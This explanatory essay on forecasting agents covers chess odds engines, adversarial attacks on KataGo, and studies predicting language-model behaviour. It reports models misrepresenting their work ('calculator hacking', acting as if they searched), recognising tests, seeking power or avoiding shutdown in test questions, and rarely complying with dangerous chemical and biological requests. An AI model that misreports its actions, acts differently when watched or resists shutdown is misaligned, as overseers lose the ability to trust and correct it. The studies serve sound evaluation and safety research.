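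There was already some evidence that a stronger player could do better. The grandmaster Hikaru Nakamura had reached a rating of 2500 on Chess.com in a series where he gave away his queen in every game. Several readers predicted that an engine trained to exploit human mistakes would do far better than Stockfish at queen odds.

### Engines trained to play from behind

Leela's developers built such engines, starting with a setting called *contempt*, which adjusts Leela's play for a weaker opponent. This wasn't enough for every handicap. Leela Chess Zero's *The Leela Piece Odds Challenge* (2024) reports that ordinary networks played especially badly without a bishop, as if it were still on the board.

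Volunteers then trained networks for particular handicaps, and these networks were much stronger than contempt alone, according to *One million games by LeelaOddsBots*. A commenter on *Some data from LeelaPieceOdds* says they trained Leela against versions of Maia, the network that imitates human moves. So the odds bots may win partly because their training taught them which mistakes people tend to make.

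Chess engines that give their opponents material odds don't always play the objectively best move. The grandmaster Matthew Sadler explains that keeping the position tense matters more in these games, even if it means sacrificing another pawn or two.

Before these networks, the best official record for an engine starting a knight down against grandmasters was 3 wins, 8 draws and 10 losses, a score of 33%, at the time control discussed in *Fine tuning lc0 network for odds games* (Marcogio9, 2024). The next table shows some of Leela's later results.

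| Opponent | Leela's handicap | Speed | Leela's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nakamura | Knight | Blitz | 14 out of 16 (88%) |
| Nakamura | Rook | Blitz | 9.5 out of 14 (68%) |
| Top-50 grandmasters, average rating 2714 | Rook | Mostly blitz | 44.5 out of 59 (75%) |
| Players in Jerusalem, average rating 2166 | Rook | Slow | 22 out of 31 (71%) |
| Grandmaster Jeffery Xiong | Queen, for Xiong's knight | Blitz | 14 out of 34 (41%) |

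Nakamura's results come from *Hikaru completes trilogy with Leela* (Kaufman, 2025). Larry Kaufman, a grandmaster who helps run the bots, writes that Nakamura expected the missing rook to matter more and was surprised to lose the match. A third match, at queen odds and with even less time per player, was a draw.

Xiong was the only player to win a $300 prize for scoring more than half the points over 30 games against the queen-for-knight bot. Several other grandmasters tried and failed. The runner-up, the international master Felix Xie, scored 25 points to Leela's 32.

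Online results probably make the bots look somewhat stronger than they are. *Some data from LeelaPieceOdds* suggests that people who win consistently tend to stop or try a harder handicap, while people who lose keep playing. Online players may also move too fast because Leela does. The Jerusalem tournament was a stricter test, with prize money, measures against cheating and 90 minutes per player plus 30 seconds a move. Leela Chess Zero's *Leela Odds Tournament in Jerusalem* (2025) reports that nobody won there at rook odds with an accuracy below 97%, as measured by Lichess using Stockfish. But many of the players were young and improving, so their ratings may have understated their strength.

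Even so, titotal's 90% at queen odds was a poor guide to what an engine could do. *I toast to LeelaqueenOdds and its creators* (Kaufman, 2025) cites a survey of blitz games which found that a player needed a Lichess rating of about 2767 to score 50% against the queen-odds bot when it had White. titotal's Lichess blitz rating was 1200.

titotal's broader claim still seems right, because Leela also loses if the handicap is large enough. One commenter on *Some data from LeelaPieceOdds* had played only about 15 ordinary games of chess in their life. They beat Leela within about ten attempts when it started without both bishops and both knights. titotal was right that there is a limit, but Stockfish made it look much easier to reach than it was.

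A handicap also helps stronger players more than weaker ones. Kaufman, whom titotal quotes, estimated that a knight handicap is worth around 1,000 rating points to a player near international master level, but perhaps 50 to an average eight-year-old. A forecast for a handicap game therefore has to account for the human's skill as well as the missing piece.

### A weakness in superhuman Go programs

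In Go, two players take turns placing stones on a board, and a weaker player can start with extra stones. One reader of titotal's essay estimated that KataGo, the strongest publicly available Go program, could give the world's best players three or four extra stones and have an even game. In 2023, Kellin Pelrine, a Go expert but not a professional, gave a KataGo bot nine extra stones and won.

Pelrine learned how to do this from another program. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) trained a program to beat KataGo by having it play repeatedly against a fixed version of KataGo. When the attacking program looked ahead, it used KataGo's neural network to predict KataGo's replies. These predictions were imperfect because they left out KataGo's search, but they were good enough for the program to find moves that led KataGo into serious mistakes.

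The first attack exploited the rule that a game of Go ends when both players pass. The attacking program got KataGo to pass while KataGo was behind on points, and won 99.9% of games when KataGo played without searching ahead. The researchers then stopped KataGo from passing too early, and the attack lost all 1,000 games against the repaired version.

Researchers trained a second attacking program, which got KataGo to form a large ring of stones, then surrounded and captured the whole ring. The attacker won 97.3% of 1,000 games against the original KataGo set to 4,096 *visits* (a measure of how much it searches) per move. At that setting, KataGo is much stronger than any human. Even with 10 million visits per move, which can take over an hour on a powerful home computer, KataGo lost 72% of 50 games.

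KataGo also estimates its own chance of winning. In games against this program, the estimate was typically above 99% for most of the game, so a spectator relying on it would have been almost certain of the wrong result. The estimate collapsed shortly before the program captured the ring, often one move before.

The attacking program is bad at Go in general, and even amateurs can beat it. Elo ratings can't represent this because they give each player a single number. The program's 97.3% score against KataGo would put it about 620 points above KataGo. KataGo is far above amateurs, so the program would be rated even further above the amateurs who can beat it.

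Pelrine studied the program's games and then used the attack without a computer's help, winning more than 90% of games against a top-ranked KataGo bot on a public server. Other players have since used it against several other strong Go programs. titotal had compared beating Stockfish to stumbling on a bug, and in Go people had found something like a bug that they could use deliberately.

An average win rate can hide such a weakness. Suppose a program wins 99.9% of its games against ordinary opponents but only 10% against people who know the attack. If one opponent in a thousand knows it, the program still wins 99.8% of its games. People had used KataGo since 2019, and Wang and colleagues knew of nobody who had exploited these weaknesses before. Once the attack is public, forecasters can't use the old average to predict a game against someone who has learned it.

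### Attempts to repair it

In December 2022, KataGo's developers began starting 0.08% of its training games from positions where the ring attack was underway. This soon protected KataGo against the original attacking program. Wang and colleagues then trained that program further, and it won 47% of its games against the new KataGo at 4,096 visits.

Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested three repairs. They started with the developers' approach, in a KataGo network from May 2024 that had practiced on many more of these positions. They also put KataGo through nine rounds in which one program looked for new attacks and KataGo learned to resist them. And they trained a Go program with a different kind of neural network, a vision transformer, in case the old design was the cause. New attacks still succeeded against all three when the defending programs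 used 65,536 visits per move:

| Repair | Games won by the best new attack |
|---|---|
| More practice on ring positions | 56% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defense | 42% |
| A different kind of network | 78% |

All of these attacks captured a ring of stones, though its size and shape varied. People can easily learn to defend against all of them, but the programs learned to stop particular variants without learning the general idea. Tseng and colleagues also found an attack that didn't use a ring. It made KataGo give away two stones unnecessarily, and won 91% of games against a December 2023 version of the program at 512 visits.

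The repairs helped somewhat. The program that had been through nine rounds lost 81% of its games to one newly trained attack at 512 visits, but only 4% at 4,096. Attackers generally needed more computing power. Tseng and colleagues suggest that training against a large enough variety of attacks might eventually work, but finding new attacks took 18 times as much computing power as learning to resist them.

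### When an outcome forecast is sound

Forecasting who will win requires knowing what the agent is trying to do. When titotal was a child, their father, a strong chess player, played without his queen so that he could otherwise play normally instead of badly on purpose. If he had decided to lose, a forecast based on his rating would have been wrong.

An engine's goal is not always obvious. Leela's odds bots often accept an early draw by repeating moves, because they play as if the opponent were strong enough to make the game even. In Jerusalem, weaker players took these draws, while stronger ones played on and often lost. As a result, Leela's performance rating was 2417 against titled players but only 2321 overall.

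The agent also has to be competent in the situation it will face. Stockfish is superb at ordinary chess but was not good at playing without a queen. KataGo played superbly until it had to defend a ring of stones. Past behavior can be misleading when conditions are unfamiliar, as with the medical AI, but KataGo's weakness appeared on an ordinary board under its usual rules. So besides asking how often the agent has won, a forecaster should ask whether anyone has tried hard to make it fail.

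The forecaster also needs results from a similar setting. At rook odds, Leela performed like a 2909 player in blitz, but like a 2321 player in the slow games in Jerusalem. For a player rated 2400 in a slow game against it, the expected score is 5% based on the blitz figure and 61% based on the slow one. The bot and the missing piece are the same, but the human has more time to think. The type of opponent matters too, since KataGo's reputation came from games against people who didn't know about the ring attack.

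Even a reliable forecast that an agent will succeed doesn't predict the side effects. In chess, side effects hardly matter, because a win counts the same however many pieces the winner gives up. But a driver's record of getting to the airport on time can make a passenger almost certain of catching a flight, without showing whether the driver will speed or scrape a parked car on the way.

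## Predicting what language models will do

A chess engine has one goal and a few dozen legal moves at each turn. A general-purpose language model may have to divide money in one conversation and repair a program in the next, and its answer can be any text or any command that its tools accept. A forecaster therefore can't list the model's options and often has to guess its goal.

### Guessing a chatbot's economic choices

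In January 2025, 300 people in the United States took part in an online experiment that He, Shorrer and Xia (2026) describe in *Human Misperception of Generative-AI Alignment*. Participants first made nine decisions for themselves, playing for tokens worth a tenth of a cent each. They then learned that an AI chatbot had made the same decisions thousands of times on behalf of a busy human user, read the instructions it had received, and predicted its average choice. Each prediction within 10% of the right answer earned 10 cents. The chatbot was OpenAI's GPT-4o, though the participants didn't know which model it was.

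The table gives the averages for six of the problems. In the gift problems, the player could give tokens to a randomly chosen participant. In the prisoner's dilemma, each of two players earns more by defecting, whatever the other does, but each earns more if both cooperate than if both defect.

| Problem | People's own choice | Their prediction for GPT-4o | GPT-4o's choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bet from 100 tokens, 35% chance of tripling the bet | 32 | 36 | 12 |
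| Bet from 200 tokens, 50% chance of 2.5 times the bet | 92 | 97 | 123 |
| Gift from 100 tokens | 27 | 32 | 49 |
| Gift from 100 tokens, doubled for the recipient | 29 | 33 | 64 |
| Cooperation in a prisoner's dilemma | 57% | 51% | 10% |
| Guess two-thirds of the group's average guess (0–100) | 51 | 49 | 24 |

In eight of the nine problems, the average prediction differed from the average human choice in the right direction, but by only 8–20% of the gap between that choice and GPT-4o's. In the first bet, participants on average expected GPT-4o to bet more than people did, but it bet less. Assuming that GPT-4o would bet the same as the average person would have been more accurate there than the participants' average prediction.

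GPT-4o's choices don't point to any simple goal either. A system that maximized its user's tokens would defect in the prisoner's dilemma and keep everything in the gift problems. GPT-4o defected about 90% of the time, but it gave away about half in the gift problems. A forecaster who had seen only one of these results would probably have been wrong about the other.

Participants also expected GPT-4o to share their preferences. For every 10 extra tokens someone gave away out of 100, they predicted on average that GPT-4o would give 3.5 more. This happened to some degree in every problem. Since everyone was predicting the same number, these personal differences could only increase their average squared error.

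To check whether people were simply repeating their earlier answers, He and colleagues included a tenth problem, a gift from 200 tokens, that participants had to predict without having faced it themselves. Those who had been generous in the other gift problems still predicted a larger gift. Their choices in any one of those problems explained 10–18% of the variation in predictions, while their choices in either betting problem explained less than 4%.

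Experience with AI didn't noticeably improve the predictions. In a follow-up, 300 other people predicted the choices of fellow participants instead. They projected their own preferences about as strongly, but this is a reasonable shortcut for predicting people, and their predictions were much more accurate. On average, they predicted a gift of 24 tokens out of 100, and the actual figure was 20.

These errors may be larger or smaller with newer models. GPT-4o also had to answer without first working through the problem. Most of the problems have no correct answer, so participants misjudged an unfamiliar agent, but not necessarily a more capable one.

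More capable models may be easier to predict for a forecaster who has seen some of their other answers. *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* (2026) inferred a single underlying belief from some of a model's responses, such as the probabilities it stated, and used it to predict the rest, such as its decisions. For highly capable models, this method explained 60–90% of the variation. It worked much less well for weaker models, whose answers were less consistent with any one belief. The medical AI's choice was also easier to predict if it reliably acted on its knowledge.

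### From a thousand queries to a hundred thousand

An average reveals little about rare behavior. If a model gives dangerous instructions once in a million requests, a test with a thousand requests will almost certainly miss it. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, proposed a way to forecast such failures from a small test. Most of the team worked at Anthropic. The method has four steps:

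1. For each test query, estimate the probability $p$ that the model's response shows the unwanted behavior. Even a query that the model nearly always refuses may have a probability of 1 in 10,000.
2. Take the ten queries with the highest probabilities and convert each $p$ to a score, $-\ln(-\ln p)$.
3. Fit a straight line between these scores and the logarithm of how rare such queries are, such as 1 in 100 or 1 in 1,000.
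4. Extend the line to rarer queries. The 1-in-100,000 query is roughly the worst one to expect among 100,000.

Each tenfold increase in the number of queries shrinks the logarithm of the highest probability by the same fraction. *Extreme value theory*, the branch of statistics that deals with maximums, gives a reason to expect a straight line. For many kinds of random quantity, the largest values follow a pattern called the Gumbel distribution, however the other values are distributed.

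Here is an example with invented numbers. For simplicity, it uses two measured points instead of ten.

| Number of queries | Highest probability | As a power of ten |
|---|---|---|
| 100 (measured) | 0.01% | $10^{-4}$ |
| 1,000 (measured) | 0.1% | $10^{-3}$ |
| 10,000 (forecast) | 0.56% | $10^{-2.25}$ |
| 100,000 (forecast) | 2.1% | $10^{-1.69}$ |

The exponent shrinks by a quarter in each row. So if a developer's worst test query succeeds one time in 1,000, the developer should expect the worst of users' first 100,000 queries to succeed about one time in 50.

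Jones and colleagues tested the method on requests for instructions about 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. They mostly forecast the probability of one specific harmful answer, because calculating it takes little compute. When they extrapolated from 900 queries to 90,000, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value.

Across all the sizes tested, 72% of forecasts were that close, and the typical error (averaged on a logarithmic scale) was a factor of about 50. If both figures describe the same forecasts, the other 28% must have missed by a factor of more than 3,000 on average. The method's forecasts were too low in 34% of cases, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a bell curve to all the scores instead of a line to the top ten. Forecasts that are too low are more dangerous than those that are too high, because they make a model look safer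 than it is.

The method did better on multiple-choice questions about whether a model would, for example, seek power or avoid being shut down. The 100,000 queries in this test were different background instructions, such as telling the model to act as a medical assistant. Forecasts of the highest probability of a bad answer were off by 5 percentage points on average. They were off by 14 points when no test query had made the bad answer the more likely one, which is when a developer would most need the forecast.

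Small probabilities add up, so a model can be almost certain to eventually give a harmful answer even if no single query looks risky.

These forecasts look ahead by a number of queries rather than a length of time. The experiments covered at most 1,000 times as many queries as the test, while popular models receive billions a day. The test queries also came from the same source as the later ones, whereas real users find new uses for a model, and people trying to misuse it change their approach when one fails.

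### Repeated sampling as a forecast

Language models usually choose their words partly at random, so asking the same question many times shows how often each kind of answer occurs. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) sent 313 harmful requests to five small models, 10,000 times each. Meta's Llama 3.1 8B complied with 1.6% of the requests when it answered each one once, always choosing the most likely next word, but it complied at least once with 74% of them over the 10,000 tries.

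Drawing that many samples takes a lot of compute. The researchers needed fewer because they altered the model's internal activity to make it misbehave more often, then corrected for the change. If the altered model is 100 times as likely as the original to give a particular harmful answer, that answer counts as a hundredth of a case. With this method, 500 samples were enough to estimate probabilities of around 1 in 10,000.

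Repeated sampling resembles a weather ensemble but differs in two important ways. First, a weather model only approximates the atmosphere, while sampling runs the actual system being forecast, so with enough samples the frequencies will closely match the true probabilities for a given prompt and settings. Second, repeated sampling starts from the same prompt every time, while an ensemble starts from many slightly different conditions.

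That second difference matters a lot. Angell and colleagues found that ordinary rewording of a request could change the probability of a harmful answer by several orders of magnitude. So a forecast from ten thousand samples of one wording can be precise for that wording but bad for the next user's. A forecaster can also vary the prompts, which makes the method more like an ensemble. But that covers only the changes the forecaster thinks of, and past behavior alone can't rule out any action after an unspecified change, as the theorem about the new hospital showed.

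The spread of the samples can still be informative, as it is in weather forecasting. *When Agents Disagree With Themselves* (Mehta, 2026) tested four models on 200 questions, which they answered by searching for and reading documents, with ten runs per question. When a model took at most two different sequences of actions over the ten runs, 82–87% of its answers were right. When it took four or more, this fell to 41–65%, partly because those questions were harder.

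Runs can agree and still be wrong. On 5.5–10% of the questions, depending on the model, the runs followed nearly the same path to the wrong answer. Those questions would have been easy for someone forecasting only what the model would do, rather than whether it would be right.

### Replaying old conversations with a new model

Developers also need to forecast how a model will behave before anyone outside the company has used it. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026) describes how OpenAI does this. The company takes real ChatGPT conversations with an older model, removes the last reply and has the new model write a replacement. The share of new replies that show a given kind of misbehavior is the forecast of how often it will occur after release. The researchers checked such forecasts using about 1.3 million conversations from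 four releases in the GPT-5 series.

For types of forbidden content whose rates changed by a factor of at least 1.5, the method correctly predicted whether the rate would rise or fall 92% of the time. OpenAI's usual test, which uses prompts that caused trouble in the past, was right 54% of the time.

Assuming that nothing will change is a harder baseline to beat. For GPT-5.4, the simulation beat this baseline in 11 of 20 categories but was no better on average. It did better in 8 of the 11 categories whose rates changed by a factor of at least 1.5, but in only 3 of the 9 whose rates changed less. The simulation is therefore most useful when a new model behaves differently from the old one, which is also when a developer most needs a warning.

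The largest error concerned "calculator hacking", in which the model uses its web browser as a calculator but acts as if it had searched for something. The forecast for GPT-5.4 was 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, but the actual rate was 35.2, or 21 times as high. Most of this error came from differences between the test setup and the real product. Without such differences, the largest error in any category would have been a factor of about 2.5.

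Changes in what users asked mattered less, but the releases were consecutive and only months apart. When Williams and colleagues used public conversations from 2023–2024 instead, the average error rose from a factor of 1.75 to a factor of 2.44.

Real conversations are also useful because a model may behave differently when it recognizes a test, which makes it a mild version of the agent that reacts to a forecast. When given transcripts to classify, GPT-5.2 labeled at least 98.9% of those from traditional tests as tests, compared with 5.4% of those from real conversations. The rate for simulated conversations was close to that for real ones.

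The method still misses very rare failures. A failure that occurs once in 10 million conversations has only about a 10% chance of appearing in a sample of a million. Old conversations also can't show what a model will do with a tool that didn't exist when they took place.

Agents are harder to simulate than chatbots because one task can involve hundreds of commands, each of which may change files or contact other systems. Williams and colleagues had a second model make up the results of those commands, with access to a copy of the code and records of past results. A judge based on GPT-5.4 mistook the simulated work for real work 49.5% of the time, about as often as it would by guessing.

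### How many steps ahead?

Most measurements of how well one model predicts another's next action come from attempts to make agents faster. A program that predicts an agent's next command can run it early and have the result ready. The prediction usually has to match the command exactly, including details such as the wording of a search query.

In *Speculate While You Reason*, Ji, Liu and colleagues (2026) measured how often smaller models could guess the next command Qwen3-4B would issue. Qwen3-4B has 4 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model). On airline customer-service tasks, a model with 0.6 billion parameters guessed correctly 17% of the time, and one with 1.7 billion 25% of the time. Qwen3-4B itself was the best predictor, at 37%.

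Even that is a low score for a copy of the same model, but the copy had to guess immediately, while the agent could reason before acting. A copy of Deep Blue would have had the same problem with less time on the clock. Training Qwen3-4B to predict its own commands raised its average score across five sets of tasks from 29% to 61%, without making it worse at the tasks. *Speculative Actions* (Ye, Ahuja and colleagues, 2025) reports that faster models correctly guessed up to 55% of an agent's next actions in other settings, such as games and online shopping.

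Accuracy falls quickly beyond the next step. *AOSpec* (2026), which describes another system for speeding up agents, reports accuracy one, three and five steps ahead. The table also shows Mehta's measurements of how often two runs of the same agent, Llama 3.1 70B, agreed. The agents and tasks differ, so only the general pattern is comparable.

| Steps ahead | Correct predictions of an agent's actions | Agreement between two runs of one agent |
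|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20.9% | 38% |
| 2 | not given | 27% |
| 3 | 2.4% | 13% |
| 5 | 1.2% | not given |

With a threshold of 5% correct, the horizon in the first column is one or two steps. Accuracy still falls more slowly than it would if the guesses were independent, when the chance of three correct guesses in a row would be 0.9% and the chance of five would be 0.04%. The correct guesses probably cluster in routine stretches of work, as they seem to in chess.

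Part of the difficulty seems to come from variation between runs of the same agent, shown in the second column, rather than from the forecaster. If two runs of an agent agree only 13% of the time by the third step, a forecaster who predicts that step by running an exact copy once will be right about 13% of the time. The agreement rate varies between models. Two runs of Claude Sonnet 4.5 still agreed 74% of the time at the second step.

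Developers can reduce the randomness by lowering a setting called *temperature*. In a small test at temperature zero, Claude took the same path in every run, while Llama still averaged 2.3 different paths in five runs. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (2026) describes two runs of another model at temperature zero that were identical for 93 tokens (words or parts of words) and then diverged. Once one token differs, the probabilities of all later tokens change.

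Clearer instructions help too. *How Consistent Are LLM Agents?* (2026) found that runs first diverged at step 2.2 on average, and that task ambiguity affected consistency more than the choice of model did.

These horizons all describe programs predicting other programs. Nobody appears to have measured how many steps ahead people can predict a more capable agent during a long task. Requiring exact matches would be too strict a test, because an overseer may only need to know that an agent is about to delete a folder, not which command it will use.

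Forecasts of outcomes seem to reach further. *Latent Programming Horizons in Coding Agents* (Silva, Tu and Monperrus, 2026) recorded the internal activity of two mid-sized models as they repaired software, and trained simple classifiers to predict from it whether the code would pass its tests some number of steps later. Accuracy here is the chance that a classifier ranks a randomly chosen success above a randomly chosen failure, which is 50% for guessing.

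For one of the models, the classifier's accuracy on two sets of tasks was 77% and 82% for the current code, 55% and 65% for the code 25 steps later, and 52% and 60% at 50 steps. On the first set, it was barely better than guessing by 25 steps ahead. Some of the remaining accuracy may come from detecting how hard the task is, which doesn't change from step to step, rather than anything the model has planned. The method also requires access to the model's internals, which outsiders usually don't have.

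*AgentTime* (2026) had three recent models forecast their own running time on 222 tasks and then do the tasks in separate runs. On average, Anthropic's Fable 5.1 overestimated by a factor of 1.3, OpenAI's Astra by 1.4 and OpenAI's Sol by about 3. Sol's error was fairly steady across short and long tasks, so dividing its estimate by three would give a much better forecast.
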